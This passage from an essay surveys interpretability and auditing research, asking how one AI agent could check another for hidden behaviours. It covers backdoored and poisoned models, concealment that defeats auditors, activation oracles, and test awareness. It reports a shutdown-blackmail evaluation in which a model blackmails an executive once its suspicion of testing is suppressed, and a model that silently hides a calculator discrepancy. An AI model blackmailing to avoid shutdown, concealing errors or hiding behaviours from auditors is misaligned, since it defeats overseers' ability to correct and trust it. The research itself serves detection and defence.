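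Crude training can also damage a model in ways that mislead auditors. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two models with a planted quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk 71 per cent of the time, but one had become so poor at ordinary conversation that it repeated itself. A tool that reads a model's provisional next words from its middle layers found words related to the quirk less often in that model than in the other.

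They found a similar pattern in 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a collection made with several training methods. The same tool worked better on models that had retained more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. If this holds for larger models, some experiments have underestimated what an inspector could read from the activations of a healthy commercial model. But Wang and colleagues also found that training on documents left unnaturally clear traces in the activations, which would lead experiments to overestimate it. The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much.

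One remedy is to plant flaws that a model could plausibly pick up by accident. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to have three such biases, including one towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. They preserved more of the models' general abilities by training them on pairs of better and worse answers, and by averaging the resulting weights with the original weights. Again, an AI auditor's success in finding the biases depended on how closely a model still resembled the original.

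The most useful results for A are probably comparisons within a single experiment that keep the behaviours the same and change only the training. Averaged over AuditBench's tools, the auditing agent found 51.3 per cent of behaviours that models had learned from documents with lighter concealment, but only 22.2 per cent of the same behaviours when models had learned them from conversations with stronger concealment. If A searches B and finds nothing, how strongly that suggests B has no hidden behaviours therefore depends heavily on how B was trained. A has B's weights but no record of how B's developer trained it, so A can't tell which rate to expect.

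## Experiments in which language models read raw weights

The auditors in those experiments learned most from running a model in unusual ways or reading its training data. With conventional software, an expert can often skip such tests and read the code. The nearest equivalent for a learned agent is to give its weights to a capable AI model and ask what the weights do. Researchers had barely tried this with general-purpose language models before November 2026, when a blog post from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prompted a rush of studies.

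### The MIT experiments

Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab published the post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026. They printed the weights of neural networks as rows of numbers, gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked in plain English what each network did. They also asked Astra to repair faulty networks and to write new ones number by number. They call reading and writing weights this way, without training, *weight-space programming*.

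*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises experiments in which Astra received the weights of four networks that played simple video games (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway). Astra named all four games without tools or a list of possible answers. It also recognised whether three small image generators drew circles, squares or triangles.

Another test used networks of about 7 million weights that predict text one character at a time. The researchers removed the layers that connect each network's numbers to characters. Astra still identified whether each network had learned from Python code, English, or Japanese written in Latin letters. It also identified exactly which *attention heads* (components that draw on other positions in the text) copy earlier passages.

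The test closest to A's problem used pairs of models built from Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. One model in each pair was sycophantic, and Astra had to identify it. Given only the weights, it failed in all four attempts. The researchers then let it write prompts and see the models' attention patterns, which record how much each attention head draws on each part of a text. With this evidence from running the models, Astra identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

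Oksanen (2026) reports in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* that Takehi and his co-authors called their results very early and ran most experiments only once. Other groups published follow-up studies within ten days. These are also hasty, but several have the repeated runs and controls that the post lacked.

### What a reader gets from the numbers

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers did depend on the weights.

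Much of the information was easy to read from the first layer, though. Each network received a 10 × 10 grid with separate inputs for the agent, moving objects, targets and obstacles, and the prompt labelled these inputs. If an object never appears in a square, its input there is always zero, so training never adjusts the weights attached to that input and they keep their small starting values. The first layer's weights therefore show where each kind of object appeared. The blogger Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code turn those weights into a picture in which a person can spot Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

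Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on games outside the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the agent hits them with an action that does nothing in the other games. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them and avoiding the hitting action. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets as it falls towards a spaceship. Astra described the asteroid's movements almost exactly but did not identify the ship as the source of the bullets.

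In a third game, the agent never leaves the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run in three, the language model worked this out by reasoning that the two actions must do something because they had strong weights. This was a real inference about behaviour, but an exception. A would learn from an equivalent reading of B that B deals with processors, deadlines and another company's agent, but not what B does at 06:00.

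Language models also use memory to fill gaps in what they read from weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Some had been trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, which are nearly always listed in the same order. Claude noticed that the final layer's weights split the ten outputs into a group of four and a group of six, which correspond to the vehicle classes and the animal classes.

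Ahmed then changed only the order of the outputs. Claude found the four vehicle outputs in their new places but named them by the usual order, so it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. In another test, a satellite image classifier with 99.57 per cent accuracy had a unit that responded to dark green. Claude correctly traced the unit to one of the outputs, which stood for trees, but called that output "frog" because it had decided, with 70 per cent confidence, that the network sorted photographs of animals.

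Claude's arithmetic was much better than its guesses about meaning. Some networks keep running averages in which each training update leaves 0.9 of the old value, so after three updates 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. From numbers near 0.729, Claude correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Ahmed ran most tests once and allowed no tools, and he concedes that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be beyond any reader.

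Kundu, who also used Claude Opus 5.5, found the same mixture over many more runs. With networks that predict characters, Claude included the main copying head in its answer in all 15 runs, but it also named English as the training language every time, although ten of the runs used networks trained on Python or Japanese. With four Atari games, it was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It worked out from the weights which bytes of the console's memory the network uses, but it relied on its memory of published lists to know what those bytes mean, such as which one holds the position of the ball.

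A would have some advantages when reading B, because full inspection includes B's vocabulary, which links the numbers at both ends of the network to words. The layers between are harder to read because no published list gives the meaning of anything in them.

### Something is wrong, or this is what it will do

The vocabulary probably made a difference when Kundu repeated the sycophancy test. He trained three pairs of Gemma models on questions in which the user hesitantly suggests an answer. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude could run calculations on the weights but could not run the models. It picked the sycophantic model in all six attempts, two for each pair.

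Kundu had given Claude the vocabulary and the *embedding*, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Claude multiplied this table by the weights of each attention head to estimate how strongly the head would copy answer labels such as "B" or "3". Several heads in late layers copied labels much more strongly in one model than in the other, and Claude reasoned that a sycophantic model has to repeat the letter the user suggested. It also noted that an honest model has to output a letter too, and put its confidence at only 70 to 75 per cent.

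Claude's result is better than Astra's, but the evidence is weaker than the score makes it look. Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the result is closer to three successes out of three, which guessing would produce one time in eight. It is also unclear whether Astra had the embedding. In addition, copying a label is an unusually simple form of sycophancy and leaves an unusually clear trace.

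Kundu also asked where in the network the difference lay. On 200 new prompts, none of the heads that Claude had named from the weights met his standard for attending more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. This test can't settle a claim about copying, which he did not test directly. When Claude could also see attention patterns, the heads it named met the standard in all six runs.

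The Turing Institute's audits are closer to a search for a hidden trigger. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of the models so that a particular keyword makes them write gibberish. They told Astra that one of two models was poisoned and let it open the weight files but not run code. They also tested it on *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves.

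| What Astra had to pick out of a pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 |

Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17 per cent of the time, so that result could easily be luck. It would get at least 23 of 32 right about 1 per cent of the time. Astra did no better than chance on the backdoored adapters, which are the best model of the agent A should worry about because they behave normally until a keyword appears.

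Even when Astra chose correctly, it never found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour. In the models poisoned throughout training, it found that a few very rare tokens had trained embeddings that looked untrained in the clean model, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The gibberish output was drawn from the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens, so the traces probably came from that output, not from the keyword. For the models poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly concluded that they had learned to stop writing early, which was also wrong.

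An alarm of this kind shows A that something about B's weights is odd, but not whether or when B will keep the processors. It might be enough to make A refuse the deal, but these audits, like AuditBench, can't show how often healthy models set off the same alarm, because every pair contained a bad model and Astra had that information. A also has no clean version of B for comparison. If B's developer started from a public model, A could compare B with that, but a harmless change, such as a new tone of voice, would also show up. The pairs with an adapter trained to lie or scam tested this, because the other adapter gave the model a harmless persona. Astra chose correctly 72 per cent of the time.

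A reader can predict the behaviour of much smaller networks. Kundu trained an agent with 4,996 weights to land a spacecraft in a simulation, but changed the reward so that hovering carried no penalty and coming to rest was penalised as heavily as a crash. The agent learned to hover until time ran out. Claude received the agent's weights, the simulation's source code and a recording of one flight. In all five attempts, it correctly explained that the network holds vertical speed at zero and hardly responds to height. Kundu checked this and found that the main engine responded about 14 times as strongly to a unit of speed as to a unit of height.

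That describes how the agent tends to behave, and it predicts what the agent will do on later flights. Claude never guessed the altered reward, and Kundu says that nothing in the prompt could have revealed it. A hovering agent might be following a reward for hovering, or it might have learned poorly from a reward for landing. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no observer can resolve this ambiguity without further assumptions.

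### Reading numbers and running calculations

Matthew Honnibal, a software developer, objected that the MIT post had treated working from raw numbers and working with code as one ability. Astra worked from raw numbers alone in three of the post's experiments, but it could write and run code in every experiment on a language model. Liu and Yang (2026) tested these conditions separately in *Computation, not weight access*.

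They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as an invented laboratory value that raises the risk only when it exceeds 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions, and a run counted as a success if the formula captured at least half the strength of the planted effect. In some runs Astra had only the printed weights. In others it had a calculator that either had the weights loaded or gave only the network's predictions for any patient Astra made up.

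| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs, including some at sizes not shown here, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Without tools, its answers at 3,457 weights varied widely between runs. In the failed runs, Astra planned a sound calculation but wrote that it couldn't carry it out, and instead described how the network behaves around one average patient.

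Astra did read the weights of very small networks. Liu and Yang took two networks of 105 weights, reordered their hidden units and reversed the signs of half of them, making compensating changes to keep the predictions the same. This changed every weight, but Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strengths.

The runs with only predictions were as accurate as those with the weights. This fits AuditBench, where varied prompting beat most tools for reading activations. In a separate audit, Astra looked for a group of patients whose deaths the training data had under-recorded. It found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. An ordinary script also found the group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

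A can't conclude from this that B's weights are unnecessary. The medical networks had 20 inputs or fewer and responded smoothly, so Astra could sweep each input through its range and see nearly everything the network did. Liu and Yang acknowledge that this may have made the task easier. A can't sweep through every prompt that B might receive, and a trigger made of rare tokens would not show up in predictions for ordinary ones. Liu and Yang also cite a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which a model without tools did worse when it could make only a few queries than when it could read the weights. Their explanation is that performance depends on the budget for calculations and queries.

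Full inspection gives A as large a budget as it can use, but A still has to decide what to calculate. Astra could do this partly because the prompt described what each input meant.

### What a successful edit proves

Researchers can test a reading of weights as they would a reading of activations, by changing the pattern and watching the behaviour. The MIT researchers did this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba that often got stuck in loops until it ran out of space. Astra traced the loops to a pattern written by two of the layers and subtracted it. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

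When Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude, the score rose from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent, but Claude's edits were entirely different. Claude left the inner layers unchanged and edited only the output stage. It made the choice of words more random and adjusted the probabilities of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21 per cent. Two explanations that place the fault in different parts of the model both led to a working repair, so a successful edit is weaker evidence for a reading of the weights than it seems.

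Claude also repaired the hovering spacecraft. Its best edited network landed between the flags in 85.6 per cent of flights. To make it, Claude disconnected the units that training had produced and built in a landing program it remembered, which didn't require understanding the original mechanism. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that the ability is in its "infant phase" and that models still can't patch or compress large networks without serious damage elsewhere.

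### Models trained to read weights

As far as outsiders know, Astra and Claude were not specially trained to read raw weights. Another approach is to train a network for the task. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, reasons that a network's weights and architecture completely determine what it does with every input, so one could train a second network to take the weights as its input and predict some property of the first.

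*Weight Oracles*, by Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, describes language models trained in this way. According to Liu and Yang, the oracle has 3 billion weights and diagnoses properties of small transformers, such as whether they contain a backdoor. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Some of a transformer's operations, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, involve no weights, and the oracle leaves these to ordinary code, which performs them without error. The oracle is trained in stages. Ahmed reports that the oracles simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on examples held back from training.

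Simulation is of little use to A, which can already run an exact duplicate of B. Diagnosis would be much more useful, because a reader that recognised backdoors in weights would not have to guess the trigger. But a reader learns diagnosis from networks whose properties its trainers already know, which in practice means networks in which they planted backdoors. As with planted objectives, it is an open question whether the reader would recognise a backdoor that arose in some other way.

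The reader also had several hundred thousand times as many weights as the network it read, a ratio that no reader of a frontier model will have. The estimate relies on Liu and Yang, who describe their networks of 38,401 weights as about ten times larger than the oracles' targets.

### Why written networks can be read back

Language models can completely read one kind of network, the kind that a language model has written. In the MIT study, Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout from the game's rules and source code. Goworek and colleagues had it write others, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra to translate one with 20,486 weights into a Python program. Neither could run the network or simulate the game. Working separately, Claude finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers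 tested.

The two translations give the same account of how the network works. One pair of units detects the ball's direction of travel. Four more calculate where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. This account matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network.

A smaller example from Kundu makes clear why this is possible. He asked Claude to write a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. It had room for 4,610 weights, and Claude set six of them to something other than zero. They make the network calculate

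*s* = 1.0*x* + 1.7*v* + 19*θ* + 3.5*ω*,

where *x* and *v* are the position and speed of the cart, and *θ* and *ω* are the angle of the pole and the speed at which it is tipping. The network pushes the cart one way if *s* is positive and the other way if it is negative. It achieved the maximum score, and anyone who knows what the inputs mean can read the rule straight off the weights.

Written networks also use very large weights, which turn units into switches. For a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, Claude used a unit that computes tanh(1000*v*), where *v* is the car's speed. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the output is almost exactly 1 or −1 unless the speed is within about 0.003 of zero. In a program this would be a line beginning with "if". Goworek and colleagues compared Astra's Breakout network with one that had learned by trial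 and error:

| | Written by Astra | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | nearly all |
| Typical size of a weight | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

Ordinary training does not reserve each unit for a single job. The resulting behaviour is usually spread over many small contributions, with no program behind it for a reader to recover. Readers can still approximate such a network. The formulas that Astra wrote with its calculator for Liu and Yang's trained networks accounted for 88 to 98 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions. None of these studies attempted an exact translation of a trained network for the same game, so the contrast between trained and written networks is less firmly established than the perfect score for the written one.

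Some of the certainty about written networks comes from testing them on tasks small enough to check completely. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write networks for ten games and checked six of them in every position that can arise, up to 104,399 in one game. The same check works for a trained network if the game is small enough, but a trained network doesn't come with a reason for each number, as the written ones do.

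Networks written this way fail on tasks that have no short program. In Garrido Merchán's two chess endgames, they succeeded in 84.9 and 100 per cent of cases when checkmate was one move away, but in 0.57 and 9.13 per cent when they had to play the endgame through. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and these identified 50 per cent of the digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 per cent right, and a trained network of the same design gets 97 per cent.

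Developers train agents mainly for work that nobody can reduce to a few rules, such as following a conversation or judging an unusual request. The part of B that disposes it to keep a promise therefore resembles the digit network rather than the Breakout network. B could still hand a narrow job, such as returning the processors, to a written network that A can read in full.

### The size gap

The networks in these studies are tiny next to commercial ones, and readers learned less about the larger ones:

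| Network | Weights | What the reader found |
|---|---|---|
| Medical predictor, no tools (Liu and Yang) | 353 | the planted relationship |
| Hovering spacecraft (Kundu) | 4,996 | how it behaves |
| Game players (Goworek and colleagues) | about 17,000 | the layout, few of the mechanics |
| Medical predictor, calculator (Liu and Yang) | 38,401 | the planted relationship |
| Image classifiers (Ahmed) | about 125,000 | groups of outputs, often misnamed |
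| Character predictors (Kundu) | 7.1 million | the copying heads |
| Poisoned language models (Goworek and colleagues) | 190 million | which of two was poisoned |

Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion weights, is about 5,500 times as large as the poisoned models and 27 million times as large as the biggest medical network. The adapter test used a larger model than either of these, with 0.8 billion weights, but Astra only had to compare small additions to it.

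A large model has far too many weights for a language model to read as text. Kundu measured about 2.6 tokens per weight in the most compact format he tried. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 would fill 2.7 trillion tokens, and a reader with a context of a million tokens could hold fewer than 400,000 of those weights at once. Even with a model of 190 million weights, readers had to choose which parts to examine. In the Turing Institute's audits, when a smaller auditing model ran until it reached its limit, it had read about 10 million tokens, which at Kundu's rate would cover at most 2 per cent of the poisoned model's weights.

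Code removes that limit, since a program can multiply whole tables of weights without printing them. Claude analysed the Gemma models this way. Each had about 100 million trained weights, and twelve runs cost Kundu about five dollars in total. Language models are also quickly getting better at reading weights. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed and answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, whereas Opus 5 got 28 of 29 networks right in July 2026. The sizes in the table are therefore a poor guide to what an inspector far more skilled than any human could manage.

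The test with backdoored adapters better shows what a model reading weights would have to learn. Astra had the complete weights of the original model and both adapters, but in 64 attempts it never found the keyword or the behavior it triggered. Goworek and colleagues did not repeat this audit with Astra able to run code, so nobody knows how much that would have helped.

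## Experiments in reading a model's internal states as it runs

A can also run its duplicate of B on a chosen input and read the activations. Unlike the weights, these may show B's current plan, such as starting a job that will run past six. A can't learn B's disposition this way, because A would have to run B separately on every message its client might send.

Most methods read the *residual stream*, a list of numbers, usually several thousand, that a language model keeps for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. By the last layer, the model can convert it directly into a prediction of the next token. Whatever B computes in between has to pass through these lists. Nobody knows in advance what a given list means, so each method needs a way to check that its readings are accurate and not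 merely plausible.

### Features and character traits

Sparse autoencoders, which several of the auditors used, are the oldest of the methods described here. An autoencoder of this kind learns a large dictionary of directions *d*, one for each feature, and approximates an activation *h* as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any one activation. The features have no labels, so a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a feature is strong and guesses what they have in common. Researchers test the guess by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching the model's behaviour, as Anthropic did with the chocolate recipes.

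The dictionary can also lack relevant features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained an autoencoder on general text and gave it to an agent auditing the chocolate model. The agent found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the errors in reward models that explained those habits.

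*Persona vectors*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait that the inspector names in advance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains the method. Starting from a plain description of a trait, software collects activations from text that shows the trait and from text that doesn't, then subtracts one average from the other:

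*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

The model is supposed to be expressing more of the trait the further a new activation points along the vector *v*. Researchers check this by adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes. A positive multiple should strengthen the trait and a negative one should suppress it. Later researchers extracted ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of human personality, and combined them by adding them together.

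Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the trait, but a high score on an ordinary night doesn't necessarily mean that B is about to cheat. A model might also score high for dishonesty while writing a liar's lines in a play. A therefore learns more from persona vectors about the character B is currently playing than about its plans for the processors.

### Asking questions about activations

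It would be more convenient to ask what B is planning, and *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a tool for such questions. An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions about activations. It receives the question as text and the activations at positions where it would normally receive tokens. The researchers used about a million training examples and made oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Training one for a model with 8 billion weights took only ten hours on a single high-end chip. The oracles also work on modified versions of the original model without further training, which would help A if B's developer had started from a public model.

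Researchers test an oracle with questions whose answers they already know. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can pass such tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering as any reader of that text would. A already has B's context, so A would learn nothing new from such an answer.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety questions in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to check. It also cites evidence that a language model's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct, and reports the same problem in some oracles. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree.

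Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of their own. One of them, asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a story about brand names that are easy to remember. They also found that small changes in the wording of a question moved the oracles' test scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) guards against one such effect by averaging the results of two versions of a question, one asking whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and the other with the options reversed.

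An oracle's denial is no more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words, and finds that further training can leave oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle might therefore report no plan to keep the processors even though the activations contain one.

### Translating an activation into words and back

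A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. It consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version *ĥ* as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

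1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations was lost.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text that still rebuilt the activations well, so the researchers now train both halves on ordinary summaries first. To test whether the descriptions relied on a private code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

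But the descriptions contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. For example, the verbaliser produced the false statement that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. The general theme was right more often than the details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. The researchers could check accuracy only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text, and not for claims about what a model is planning.

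To test descriptions of plans, the researchers edited one and watched what the model did. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was going to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced every reference to the rabbit with a reference to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

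In a second test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, odd answers became much more common. This result was harder to dismiss than the first because the edit didn't suggest any particular number, so it had probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

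In one of their cases, Opus had to do a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where it gave the answer, but not before. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method confirmed that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. This supports their account of where the answer came from, but their claim that there was no earlier plan depends on the lack of references to deception in the earlier descriptions, and the tool that produces them can miss things.

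### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a simpler method that requires less computation. For each word in the vocabulary, the method searches for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later.

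They start with an activation in a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would alter the final layer, at that token and at all later ones. The result is a large table of slopes, called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many positions in a thousand texts to get a single table *J* for each layer. The reading of an activation *h* is then

softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)),

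where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into scores for words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are the reading. Because the slopes are averages, they pick out what the model is generally prepared to talk about, which may differ from the next word it will write.

Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the combinations that such small sets can form. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using its J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

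### A reading and its test

In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is prominent in the readings from the middle layers. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has, though "spider" might also be an association with webs that plays no part in the answer.

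Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model. They measured how much of each word's direction the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, amounts of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" (invented figures) would become 0.5 and 3. When they made this swap at every token, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has.

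Swaps like the animal one took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate idea before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" happened to contain some of the direction for "6", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published, that the core findings held up, although for some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

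Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test applied one swap to several questions. Exchanging France for China, for instance, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original word had been only weakly present. The failures don't prove that the readings were false, but A couldn't have confirmed those readings by this method.

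Gurnee and colleagues also applied the method to a decision. They showed the model a series of choices between two options and told it that the outcome had made it happy or sad. Before it answered, the reading contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these words reversed the model's choice in both cases. This is close to what A wants, which is to read B's choice before B acts on it and to have evidence that the reading matters to the choice.

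### Habits and stray thoughts

The method can miss more automatic behaviour. In another experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the J-space in every case before the swap, but the model didn't use it for the routine task of continuing the text.

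If B returns processors out of habit, or keeps them because training has made that a habit, its J-space may therefore reveal little about why. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

Words can also appear there without any intention behind them. When the researchers told a model to ignore a topic while it copied an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared more often than when they hadn't mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Telling B never to keep borrowed processors could likewise make "keep" and "processors" appear. The reading is also an unordered list, so "processors", "keep" and "client" might mean that B plans to keep the processors for its client, or that it expects A's client to do so.

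Even when a model's internal states show a clear objection, its behaviour may not change. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. In 88 per cent of cases, though, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, so an inspector who took "BUT" to mean it would change course would usually have been wrong.

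### Whether the duplicate recognises a test

Reading activations could also improve A's other main source of evidence, its trials with a duplicate of B. If the duplicate recognises that it is in a trial, it may return the processors for that reason alone, and its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what B does on a real night.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They read descriptions of its internal states at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions this happened in 2 of 50 cases, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never written that it suspected a test. Rewriting the questions to look more like real requests never raised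 the rate and often lowered it.

On one evaluation, though, the method found less suspicion than the model had expressed in its reasoning. That evaluation puts the model in charge of a company's emails, where it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It can then blackmail him. The response was thousands of tokens long, so 50 random samples easily missed the few sentences in which the model wrote that it was being tested.

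Gurnee and colleagues used the same scenario to see whether such suspicions affect the model's behaviour. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the activations of Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 to 13. So the ordinary test had missed behaviour that appeared once the model stopped treating the situation as artificial. In his commentary, Nanda objects that removing the directions may have worked partly by preventing the model from writing those words, since a model that has just written "this is a test" will act accordingly. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

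A could do the same with B by breaking the log of returns on its copy of B and suppressing any sign that B thinks it is being tested. This would give better evidence of B's disposition than an ordinary test.

### Whether a reading can certify an intention

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the optimistic case for interpretability. A deceptive model's own account of its goals is poor evidence, but he argued that interpretability could provide an independent check, something like a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

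Nanda argued a few weeks later that interpretability would not reliably detect deception in highly capable systems. The tools lose information and make errors that are hard to measure, and an inspector who finds no deception may have missed it. He still wanted researchers to keep developing the tools, but as one of several defences, alongside methods that study behaviour.

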